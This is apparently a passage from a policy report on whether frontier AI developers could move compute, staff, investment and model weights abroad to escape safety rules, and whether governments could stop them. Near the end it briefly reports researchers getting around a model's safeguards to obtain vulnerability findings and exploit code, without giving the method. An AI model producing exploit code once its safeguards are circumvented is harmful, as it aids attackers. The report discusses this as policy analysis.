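Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the time from project approval to first operation for a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. The shortest estimate was 22 months, for the United Arab Emirates, before allowing for the war with Iran. The estimate was 24 months for the United States, 34 for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. These figures exclude the search for a site and the early permits, and reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. The estimates are for a favourable location within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts.

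Build times vary widely between projects. OpenAI had the first 147 MW at Abilene running in 13 months. The fastest large project was probably the first Colossus in Memphis, where xAI installed 100,000 chips in about four months in 2024. xAI used an empty factory and gas turbines, so it skipped most of the construction and the wait for a grid connection. By March 2025 the site had 200,000 chips, used 300 MW and contained about $7 billion of hardware. A gigawatt site costs several times that. Epoch AI estimates $35 billion for the 1.1 GW site at New Carlisle, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

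The American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that builders finished the first two buildings, with 200 MW of capacity, in December 2026. The buildings are only now entering commissioning, the tests that come before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE is one of the fastest-building countries in the world and its government fully supports the project, but it took about 19 months to get 4 per cent of the planned campus to this stage.

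The European Union is even slower. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building "AI gigafactories". A year later, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, no construction had begun.

Delay is more expensive for these projects than most other costs. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre $543 million, or about 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. The model depends on many contestable assumptions, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that a haven with cheap power and slow grid connections would not attract many developers.

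A haven would also have to be safe from attack. Iran has publicly threatened the Abu Dhabi project, and in September 2026 the UAE was revising its plans for the whole campus because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus. If the conflict drags on, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the UAE to fall from first to sixth in their ranking of ten countries.

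### Old chips and new sites

The existing data centres will mostly stay where they are, but they will supply a smaller share of AI compute every year. Operators replace chips every three to six years, and world AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Even if compute only doubled each year, today's chips would supply an eighth of the total in three years. Larkfield could keep its Texas site running until the chips were obsolete, build every new site in the haven, and have nearly all its compute there by about 2030.

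That kind of move would be slow to start, because companies have already chosen many of the next sites. The five largest projects that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States and are due for completion in 2027 and 2028. The biggest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. Companies also expand old sites, which is usually easier than building new ones. Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data centre and switched to frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

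Developers would have more places to move to after 2028. Europe 2031 lists almost 24 GW of announced projects, each of a gigawatt or more, in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Some of these sites will never open. Even assuming that many of them do, it forecasts that the American share of world compute will fall only modestly, from about three quarters to a bit less than 70 per cent in 2031.

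Few countries have enough power to take over a large part of the industry, even if they wanted it. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of the average load on the American grid and 2.5 per cent of China's (Epoch AI, 2025), but most countries' grids are far smaller. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus alone could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

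### Which countries can get the chips

American export controls bar companies from sending advanced AI chips to many countries without a government licence. They cover American-designed chips made in Taiwan as well as chips made in the United States. The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them.

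The new rule formally scraps most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. It restores the earlier licence requirement for chips sent to three groups of countries that the United States considers risky, including China and most of the Gulf. It also requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, don't need a licence for those five countries, but the exporter has to report the shipment.

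Larkfield could therefore build in Malaysia fairly freely as an American company. If it moved its headquarters to the haven first, it would lose the exemption and need a licence. A developer that wants chips in one of these five countries has a good reason to keep its headquarters in the United States, at least on paper, and doing so would leave it subject to any American rule that applies to companies headquartered there.

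The rule also covers renting compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which is tiny by frontier standards. If Larkfield moved its headquarters to such a country, it would have trouble renting compute almost anywhere abroad.

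Companies in the Gulf need American approval to buy advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42, the Emirati company leading the Abu Dhabi project, and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. By comparison, the Abilene site alone had about 100,000 chips of the previous generation in December 2025. In July 2026 the United States cleared the UAE to buy chips in large numbers, after it helped the American military campaign in the Middle East, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Washington could also attach safety conditions to such licences, or use them to stop a company from leaving.

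Larkfield could send chips to Canada, Finland, Germany and most other American allies without a licence, because they are outside these licensing groups. Building in Germany is slow, but in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, Canada and Finland would both be more attractive than the United States if American projects took a year longer. Chip licences therefore exclude many possible havens, but not all of the practical ones.

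### Other reasons to build abroad

Developers may well need more sites abroad even without new safety rules. Connecting a new data centre to the grid takes up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the traditional centre of the industry, and about three years in California. Many American developers avoid this wait by burning gas on site to generate power, which can save a year or more. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says its turbines are sold out through 2028, and it is difficult to supply the largest campuses with on-site generators.

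Local opposition is also growing. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The news site Capital B reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. The planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, had already postponed a decision on an Amazon data centre because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt.

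A company that loses a vote in one town will usually try another town or state before another country. Texas already has 15 of the sites in Epoch AI's database. But a year's delay across the United States would move the country from second to fifth in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking, so these obstacles could push a good deal of building abroad.

New foreign sites are poor evidence of flight from safety rules, because companies have other reasons to build abroad. The Abu Dhabi campus, whose unveiling the American president attended, offers Emirati money and a government that can tell its utilities to hurry. Companies also build abroad to serve local customers. Better evidence would be a developer that moved its training abroad soon after a strict rule passed, to a site that was slower or more expensive than one it could have had at home, but there is no known case of this.

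### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin mining offers the best natural experiment in moving a computing industry quickly. Miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and whoever finds a valid answer first receives new bitcoins. China had nearly half of the world's mining capacity when its government announced a crackdown on mining in May 2021, and in June provinces ordered mines to close.

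The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated miners' locations from the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools. Miners use these pools to combine their computing power and share the rewards.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
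| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Most of the rise in America's share of Bitcoin mining by August came from a fall in the world total, so it doesn't show that miners had moved there within three months. If every Chinese machine had stopped and nobody else had done anything, the American share would have risen from 17 to 31 per cent. The world's mining capacity did fall by about half between May and early July. It returned to its old level around December, partly because Chinese machines were running again in new locations and partly because miners elsewhere had installed new ones. The industry therefore needed about half a year to recover from losing its main host country.

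Some miners never left China. The Cambridge figures show the Chinese share rising from nothing in August to 22 per cent in September, and people could hardly have built enough new mines in a month to account for that. The Cambridge researchers thought that many miners had carried on in secret, using foreign internet addresses to disguise their location, and later stopped bothering to hide it. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China was back to about 14 per cent of world mining, according to the data firm Hashrate Index, although the ban was still in force.

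A haven can run short of power, as Kazakhstan did in autumn 2021 after Bitcoin miners arrived faster than it could add power stations. The authorities rationed electricity to miners, and in January 2022 the grid operator cut them off. By then the country's share of global Bitcoin mining was already falling.

AI training would be much harder to move than bitcoin mining. A mining computer works on its own, needs only a slow internet connection and can run in a shed or a shipping container with fans. Miners could add machines gradually and earn money from the first one. A frontier training run needs a great many chips working together at once, connected by very fast links and usually cooled by liquid. Miners also needed no American licence to send their computers to Kazakhstan, and they had no customers to lose by moving, because a bitcoin is worth the same wherever it is mined.

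Another difference is that China banned mining outright, so miners had to move, hide or close, whereas a developer facing a safety rule can usually comply. Hiding would also be much harder for AI developers. Small mines could be concealed among other buildings, but Epoch AI can estimate the power of a frontier data centre from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Half a year is therefore better read as a minimum for moving a computing industry than as a forecast for AI.

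### Could training become easier to move?

Developers already spread some training over several sites. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained this way, and Pilz and colleagues expect the practice to grow because a single site that needed 9 GW in 2030 would struggle to get the power. Normally every chip has to share its results after each small adjustment to the model, which is difficult over long distances. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model across three continents, though it was far smaller than a frontier model.

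If this works at frontier scale, Larkfield could rent ten medium-sized sites in several countries instead of building one giant site in the haven. It would still need as many chips and as much power in total, and probably somewhat more, since the method is less efficient. The larger problem would be legal, because a rule on training "in" a country is unclear when a tenth of the run happens there. One solution is in the November export rule, which counts data centres networked to work as a unit as a single data centre when applying its threshold. A safety rule could count compute the same way.

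Developers also rely more on compute used after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. They now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for good answers, and on letting finished models reason for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this shift weakens laws that use the size of a training run to decide which models are dangerous, and that many more companies may be able to reach the frontier.

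Reinforcement learning could also make moving easier, because much of the work consists of separate attempts at problems, which can run on scattered machines with modest links. Larkfield could do its pretraining in Texas, copy the weights to the haven and finish the model there. A law that covered only pretraining would miss the part done abroad. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, which addresses the size of the run but not its location.

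However, developers haven't needed fewer chips as a result. Caputo was writing in early 2025, when several laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Developers may be able to use more kinds of site for later stages of training, but they still need a great deal of compute, and most compute is in the United States.

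Data centres in orbit would avoid grid queues and opposition from local voters, but they are at a very early stage. The start-up Starcloud put a single H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. The same month, Google announced a project to run AI chips on solar-powered satellites, with two test satellites planned for early 2027. It estimated that launch prices might fall far enough to make the idea competitive in the mid-2030s. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need more than three square kilometres of solar panels, and large radiators to get rid of the heat.

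Moving to orbit wouldn't put a developer beyond the law either. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. SpaceX had to apply to an American regulator in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. The haven could register Larkfield's satellites, but Larkfield would still need chips and a rocket, and would probably have to get both from American companies.

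## How easily could staff, investment and trained models move?

A developer with a finished data centre in a haven would still need researchers to use it and investors to fund it. Both could leave the United States faster than a power station could be moved, but they are there for reasons that would be hard to reproduce in a haven. Trained models are much easier to move, because the files can be sent across a border in an afternoon.

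### Where the researchers are

Stanford HAI, whose data exclude China, counts about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany and 34,400 in Britain. The United Arab Emirates, which can build a data centre faster than almost anyone, has about 3,100. If Larkfield moved there, it would have to bring most of its experienced researchers.

Many AI researchers have already moved country once. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, only 31 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States, and 27 per cent in China.

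The sample included 100 people with Chinese first degrees at American institutions. Six years later 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. American institutions therefore lost a little over 2 per cent of the group a year, during a period of visa delays, failed espionage prosecutions and fast-improving jobs in China. However, the study appears to classify people by where their employer has its headquarters, so someone who transferred to Google's Zurich laboratory would count as having stayed.

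Even a few departures can matter. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. By December 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the world's best open-weight model.

Net arrivals to the United States have fallen much more than the number of people already there. Stanford HAI measures arrivals minus departures as a 12-month rolling average, and the American figure fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. No other country has gained enough to offset the drop. Saudi Arabia, one of the few with a gain, was at 3.1.

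In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people with papers at two top machine-learning conferences. Respondents most often cited professional opportunities as an influence on where they would live, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships. Slightly under half said immigration policy mattered. The survey predates any frontier AI law, but it suggests that a safety rule would drive researchers away mainly if it kept them from doing the most advanced work at home. A cap on compute for self-improving AI, like the one proposed in California, might do that, but a duty to publish safety procedures wouldn't.

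### Visas and travel permits

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new applications for the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026), and in July an appeals court refused to revive it (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). Trump has since extended the order to September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026), and his administration has proposed a new fee of $103,265 through the normal rule-making process (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026).

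A frontier developer could easily afford the fee, which would cost it $10 million for a hundred hires. The uncertainty is probably worse, and it gives companies a reason to hire abroad that is unrelated to safety rules. But strict immigration policy also discourages foreigners already in the country from leaving. A researcher with a green card can lose it by moving abroad permanently, and may doubt that a new application would succeed.

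According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by InternetUA, China has limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026, and some executives' spouses and children now also need permission to travel. Rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Bloomberg suggests ambitious specialists may respond by leaving early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission.

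Famous researchers and founders can usually still find a way across a border. Students and mid-career engineers find it harder, according to an analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), who added that the "tacit layer" is what stops moving.

### Why part of a team is worth less than its share

Tacit knowledge is what people have learned from experience but not written down, such as which odd readings in a training run are harmless, or why a promising idea failed last year. It is spread across a laboratory's staff, so the person who can spot a fault in the data may not know how to fix the network between the chips, and a training run needs both skills.

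No study has examined a frontier laboratory that split in two, but research on other professions gives some idea of how a move might affect performance. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star analysts at investment banks who changed employers. The analysts' performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years, but those who took teammates along or joined a better-equipped firm showed no significant drop. Larkfield would therefore lose least if it moved whole teams to a site with at least as much compute as they had before, which is also the most expensive way to move.

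*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. Losing 10 per cent of the scientists reduced output four times as much as losing 10 per cent of the facilities, and only the loss of scientists did lasting damage. The difference would be smaller in AI, because frontier development needs facilities that can draw a gigawatt of electricity, far more than university research needed in the 1930s.

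A laboratory's entire staff can change employer very quickly when nobody has to move house. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. Persuading the same people to move their families to the haven would be harder. Those who refused could find work at a rival in San Francisco, so Larkfield's move would strengthen competitors that had stayed under the strict rule.

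### Who could pay for a frontier developer?

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Enterprise DNA. This 23-to-1 ratio overstates the gap, because private-capital databases miss a good deal of investment by Chinese state funds (The Next Web, 2026).

Europe has large savings but invests little of them in young companies. In DW's *AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026), the head of Germany's AI industry association said that financing expansion is the biggest problem for its 600 members, and that many go to the United States for this reason. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it from companies. Gulf governments control sovereign wealth funds worth several trillion dollars, though most of that money is already invested in other things.

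A new host country might have to provide financing on the scale that Anthropic needs. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Saudi Aramco's 2019 share sale in Riyadh raised $25.6 billion. Anthropic had also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. Those commitments are nearly four times the size of the European plan and equal about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter.

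Anthropic presumably expects its customers to pay most of the $895 billion over time, so a new host country wouldn't need to find that much in cash. But suppliers and lenders would have to believe that those customers would stay after the move. The commitments also discourage leaving, because a developer that left would still owe money for American data centres it no longer used, unless its contracts let it cancel or transfer the commitments.

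Investment ties a company to a country less than these sums suggest, because investors and companies don't have to be in the same country. Arm, a British chip designer, sold its shares in New York in 2023, and Gulf state funds have bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic without either company leaving San Francisco. Larkfield could move to the haven and keep raising money from Americans if they approved of the move and no law stopped them. Like the banks, these investors would want dependable courts there.

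### What a copied model is worth

Suppose Larkfield's best model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, so its files take up two terabytes. Copying them would take under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second. Security checks would take longer than the transfer.

Just holding this model in memory takes at least 25 H100 chips, which a company can rent in many countries. Serving customers on the scale of a leading developer takes hundreds of thousands of chips.

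If Larkfield arrived in the haven with its weights but without its staff or chips, it could sell a small amount of access to a model that was going out of date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Within about half a year, Larkfield's customers could probably download an equally good model for free.

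A copied model would remain dangerous after it lost its commercial value. Someone attacking computer networks doesn't need the newest model or many customers, and a few dozen chips may be enough. For a rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, one copy reaching an attacker could matter more than a whole company leaving.

A model can already replace missing staff to some extent. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users, which a developer setting up in a new data centre would badly need. If agents keep improving at this rate, a claim that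 a model is useless without its researchers may soon be wrong. But agents need chips to run on, so a company that had lost its compute would gain little from them.

A rival that can't copy the weights can imitate the model through distillation, which means collecting its answers to many questions and training another model on them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that early imitators picked up ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters but gained little accuracy on tasks their training examples didn't cover. Distillation works better for step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced with its large R1 model, which made them much better at mathematics and coding. However, DeepSeek was imitating its own model and could see all of its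 reasoning, which American developers usually hide.

A developer that distills another's model still needs compute, and it depends on others to keep building better models to copy. Distillation therefore adds more to displacement than to relocation. It helps rivals under laxer rules stay close behind the leader, and could let them catch up faster if a safety rule delayed the leader. China and the United States have each accused the other of taking its models' abilities through distillation or theft.

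### Leaving a little at a time

A developer can shift its research abroad without relocating existing staff by making all its new hires in a country with looser safety regulation. If it starts with 1,000 researchers and doubles that number each year, half will be abroad after one year and three quarters after two. The new recruits would have to learn from colleagues on another continent, but no announcement would alert the regulator to the shift.

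Escaping regulation is a poor explanation for Anthropic's growth in Europe, because most of its offices there are in or next to the European Union, whose AI rules are stricter than America's. *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (Pollina, 2026) reports that the company planned to triple its international workforce and to expand from about 200 people in London to 800. It also has offices in Dublin, Zurich, Munich and Paris. The company's stated reason was demand for its models outside the United States, and the Milan office was to begin with sales, marketing and technical support.

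Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to consider leaving the United States in early 2026, when the American government stopped using its products and declared it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use. Matthias Mieves, a German member of parliament, urged Berlin and Brussels to offer it a new base. DW reports that the head of the AI industry association doubted it could come, because its main investors included Amazon and Google and it depended on American cloud services and capital markets. Anthropic stayed, but this is only modest evidence of how hard it is for a developer to move, because Mieves himself thought success unlikely and there is no sign that Europe made a serious offer.

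Companies open research branches where researchers already work. OpenAI announced a Zurich office in December 2024 after hiring three Google DeepMind researchers who worked in the city, and Meta hired all three the following summer.

Such branches can also produce new companies. Arthur Mensch worked for Google DeepMind in Paris, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix for Meta's laboratory there, before they founded Mistral in the city in April 2023. The EU was then adding duties for large general-purpose models to its AI Act, so founders looking for lax rules would have gone elsewhere, though Mistral did lobby to weaken the duties. The three had trained in France and already worked there. Since then, as Mensch himself argues, European customers who want to depend less on American technology have given the company a market. Yang Zhilin also appears, from the outside, to have returned to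 China for the opportunities there.

AI developers could still leave a country gradually because of a stricter law, but new foreign offices and data centres are weak evidence that they are doing so. Stronger evidence would be the people who design and run the largest training runs moving to a country with laxer rules while the sales staff stayed near customers.

### Which asset is hardest to move?

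Leaving aside legal bars, the order is roughly this, from hardest to easiest.

| Asset | How long a move would take | What holds it in place | Confidence in its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in working data centres, with their power supply | About two years for a replacement site in the fastest countries | Construction, grid connections and lost revenue | High |
| A complete research group | Months for individuals, probably years for the group | Families, visas, better jobs nearby and dependence on colleagues | Moderate |
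| Investment | Weeks or months for new money, years for existing commitments | Investors' trust and long contracts | Fairly low |
| Model weights | Hours | Security measures | High |

The two middle places in the ranking could easily change. If the haven were Britain or Canada, which have many researchers, Larkfield might find staff more easily than the tens of billions of dollars it needed. In Abu Dhabi, the reverse is more likely. If AI agents took over most research work, staff would fall in the ranking and chips would matter even more, because the agents would run on them.

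## Can a government stop a developer from leaving?

A developer can copy its model weights to another country in hours if its government allows it. In June 2026 the American government forbade Anthropic to send two of its models abroad without a licence, a ban that lasted 18 days. Two months earlier, the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Neither case involved a frontier developer trying to emigrate, but together they suggest that a powerful national government has a good chance of stopping one from leaving.

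### The argument that American developers are stuck

Anders Woodruff made the fullest case for this in a February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Woodruff imagines a company that wants to get away from the American government altogether, perhaps because of restrictive regulation or because a president is using federal power against it.

A developer leaving the United States would need its chips, and taking them out of the country counts as an export even if it doesn't sell them. The president can tighten export rules without asking Congress. If the company left its chips behind, it would still have to pay for sites, staff and equipment abroad. The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, to block those payments and freeze the company's assets. American banks, cloud providers and shipping companies would then break the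 law if they helped.

The company might write off everything it owned in the United States and start again. Woodruff thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. The government could threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the company. Nearly every large international bank wants to do business in the United States, so the company would struggle even to pay salaries.

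Leaving secretly seems hopeless. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, according to Woodruff, while a frontier developer would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also need to know the plan.

Woodruff also expects the US government to have the political will to block a frontier developer's move, even to an allied country. Woodruff compares such a move to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing that it was moving to Canada, and points out that Washington has pushed European companies into obeying its sanctions on Iran. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described American dominance in AI as a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration had wanted companies to keep at least half their compute in the country. If all this is right, developers can't use relocation as leverage, and lawmakers can ignore the threats some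 developers have made.

### What the law allows

The claim about chips is the strongest. Under current rules Larkfield could ship its chips to Canada or Germany without a licence, so the government would have to act before they left. It could amend the regulations or send Larkfield an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department uses these letters increasingly often, and has sent them to Nvidia about sales to China. They normally concern dangerous uses, such as weapons programmes. A letter about Larkfield's own data centre in Toronto would stretch that purpose, but it would take effect at once, and Larkfield would have to obey it while contesting it or risk prosecution.

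Under the *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter of the United States Code, the president can block dealings in any property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order risks up to 20 years in prison.

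Foreign interest would be easy to show, because Larkfield would almost certainly have to sign a contract with somebody in the haven to set up there. A foreign threat would be harder to show, because the trouble would start with an American company's decision. A president would have to argue that the danger lay in what foreigners could do with the company's technology. That argument is plausible, since presidents have interpreted the condition broadly, as Woodruff notes, and have already used the Act to restrict American investment in chips abroad.

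The president can't use the Act to stop exports of "information or informational materials", a category that includes films, publications and compact discs. Model weights are information in the ordinary sense, though a court might not put a trillion unreadable numbers in the same category as a news report. The exemption doesn't cover material already subject to certain export controls, so the government might avoid it by first controlling the weights under export law. Woodruff lists weights among the things the president could block under the Act, which is probably the weakest part of the legal case.

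The other exemption covers transactions that ordinarily go with travel, such as buying tickets and paying living expenses. The president therefore can't use IEEPA to keep Larkfield's researchers from moving to the haven. Woodruff accepts that individuals could leave, but argues that their knowledge alone would probably not be enough to compete with the laboratories that stayed.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the same Act on 20 February 2026, when six of the nine justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that it doesn't let the president impose tariffs. Woodruff responds that a tariff is a tax, whereas blocking a developer from leaving would be an outright restriction. The majority opinion supports this distinction, because it gives blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act does allow.

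But three of the six, including Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which holds that Congress must speak clearly to give the executive a power of great economic and political importance. They counted against the tariffs the fact that no president had used the Act that way in half a century. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) points out that challengers can now use this reasoning against sanctions and export restrictions. Larkfield's lawyers would certainly try, since using the Act to confine a large American company to the country would also be new. However, only three justices accepted the reasoning, and Larkfield might win in court only after a year of being unable to pay anyone abroad.

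### Leaving in part

The better objections concern companies that want less than a complete break with the United States.

Larkfield could move its legal seat to the haven and keep renting data centres in Texas. As Woodruff replies, Washington would keep its leverage, but Larkfield would escape any rule tied to where a company is incorporated.

American companies have made this kind of move to save tax. The medical device maker Medtronic moved its legal seat to Ireland in 2015 after buying the Irish company Covidien, but kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. The Obama administration rewrote tax rules to discourage such deals, which led Pfizer to abandon a $160 billion merger with Ireland-based Allergan in 2016. The new rules made leaving less profitable but didn't forbid it. The government would probably treat a frontier developer more harshly, but a president might not use emergency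 powers to stop a change of registered address.

Model weights are also hard to keep in the country. The Biden administration briefly put them on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Woodruff's claim that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal was therefore too strong as a description of the law in February 2026. Larkfield could lawfully have sent its weights to Canada unless the government issued a special order, which it could have done only if it knew about the plan beforehand. Once a copy is abroad, officials can prosecute executives and freeze accounts, but they can't be sure of getting the copy back.

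Woodruff's argument also weakens over time, because a developer could leave its present chips behind and install the next ones abroad. Woodruff replies that the United States has great influence over the supply chain for new chips, which is a strong reply for as long as Washington wants to use that influence. Woodruff also argues that even a gradual departure would provoke a backlash. This is harder to believe, because American developers already open offices and data centres abroad, sometimes with the president's public support, and the first years of a slow departure would look much the same.

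The most obvious objection is that the Trump administration has permitted sales of advanced chips to China and the Gulf, which hardly suggests a government determined to keep AI at home. Woodruff thinks the cases differ because chip sales earn money for American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits with it. Officials can also defend the sales as a way of making other countries depend on American technology. And they can stop the sales if AI becomes more important, whereas it is hard to make a company come back.

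Because of these differences, a president would probably resist a sudden departure, but resistance is less certain if the president has some reason to favor the move. For example, an administration negotiating a large deal with a Gulf state might let a developer's next laboratory be part of it.

### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

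On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Accounts of the dispute differ. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. An unnamed official called the export controls "a last resort", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed it in an open letter.

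On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again. Its new letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Four days later the department lifted the remaining restrictions, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promises the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for its tests.

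Lawyers mostly doubted the order. It took the form of an "is informed" letter, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China while restricting citizens of every foreign country. The larger question was whether a foreigner who types a prompt into a model and reads the answer has received an export at all, since the user never sees the weights. Export rules treat showing source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but not showing them the machine-readable version of a program, even though a determined engineer could work back from it to the source code.

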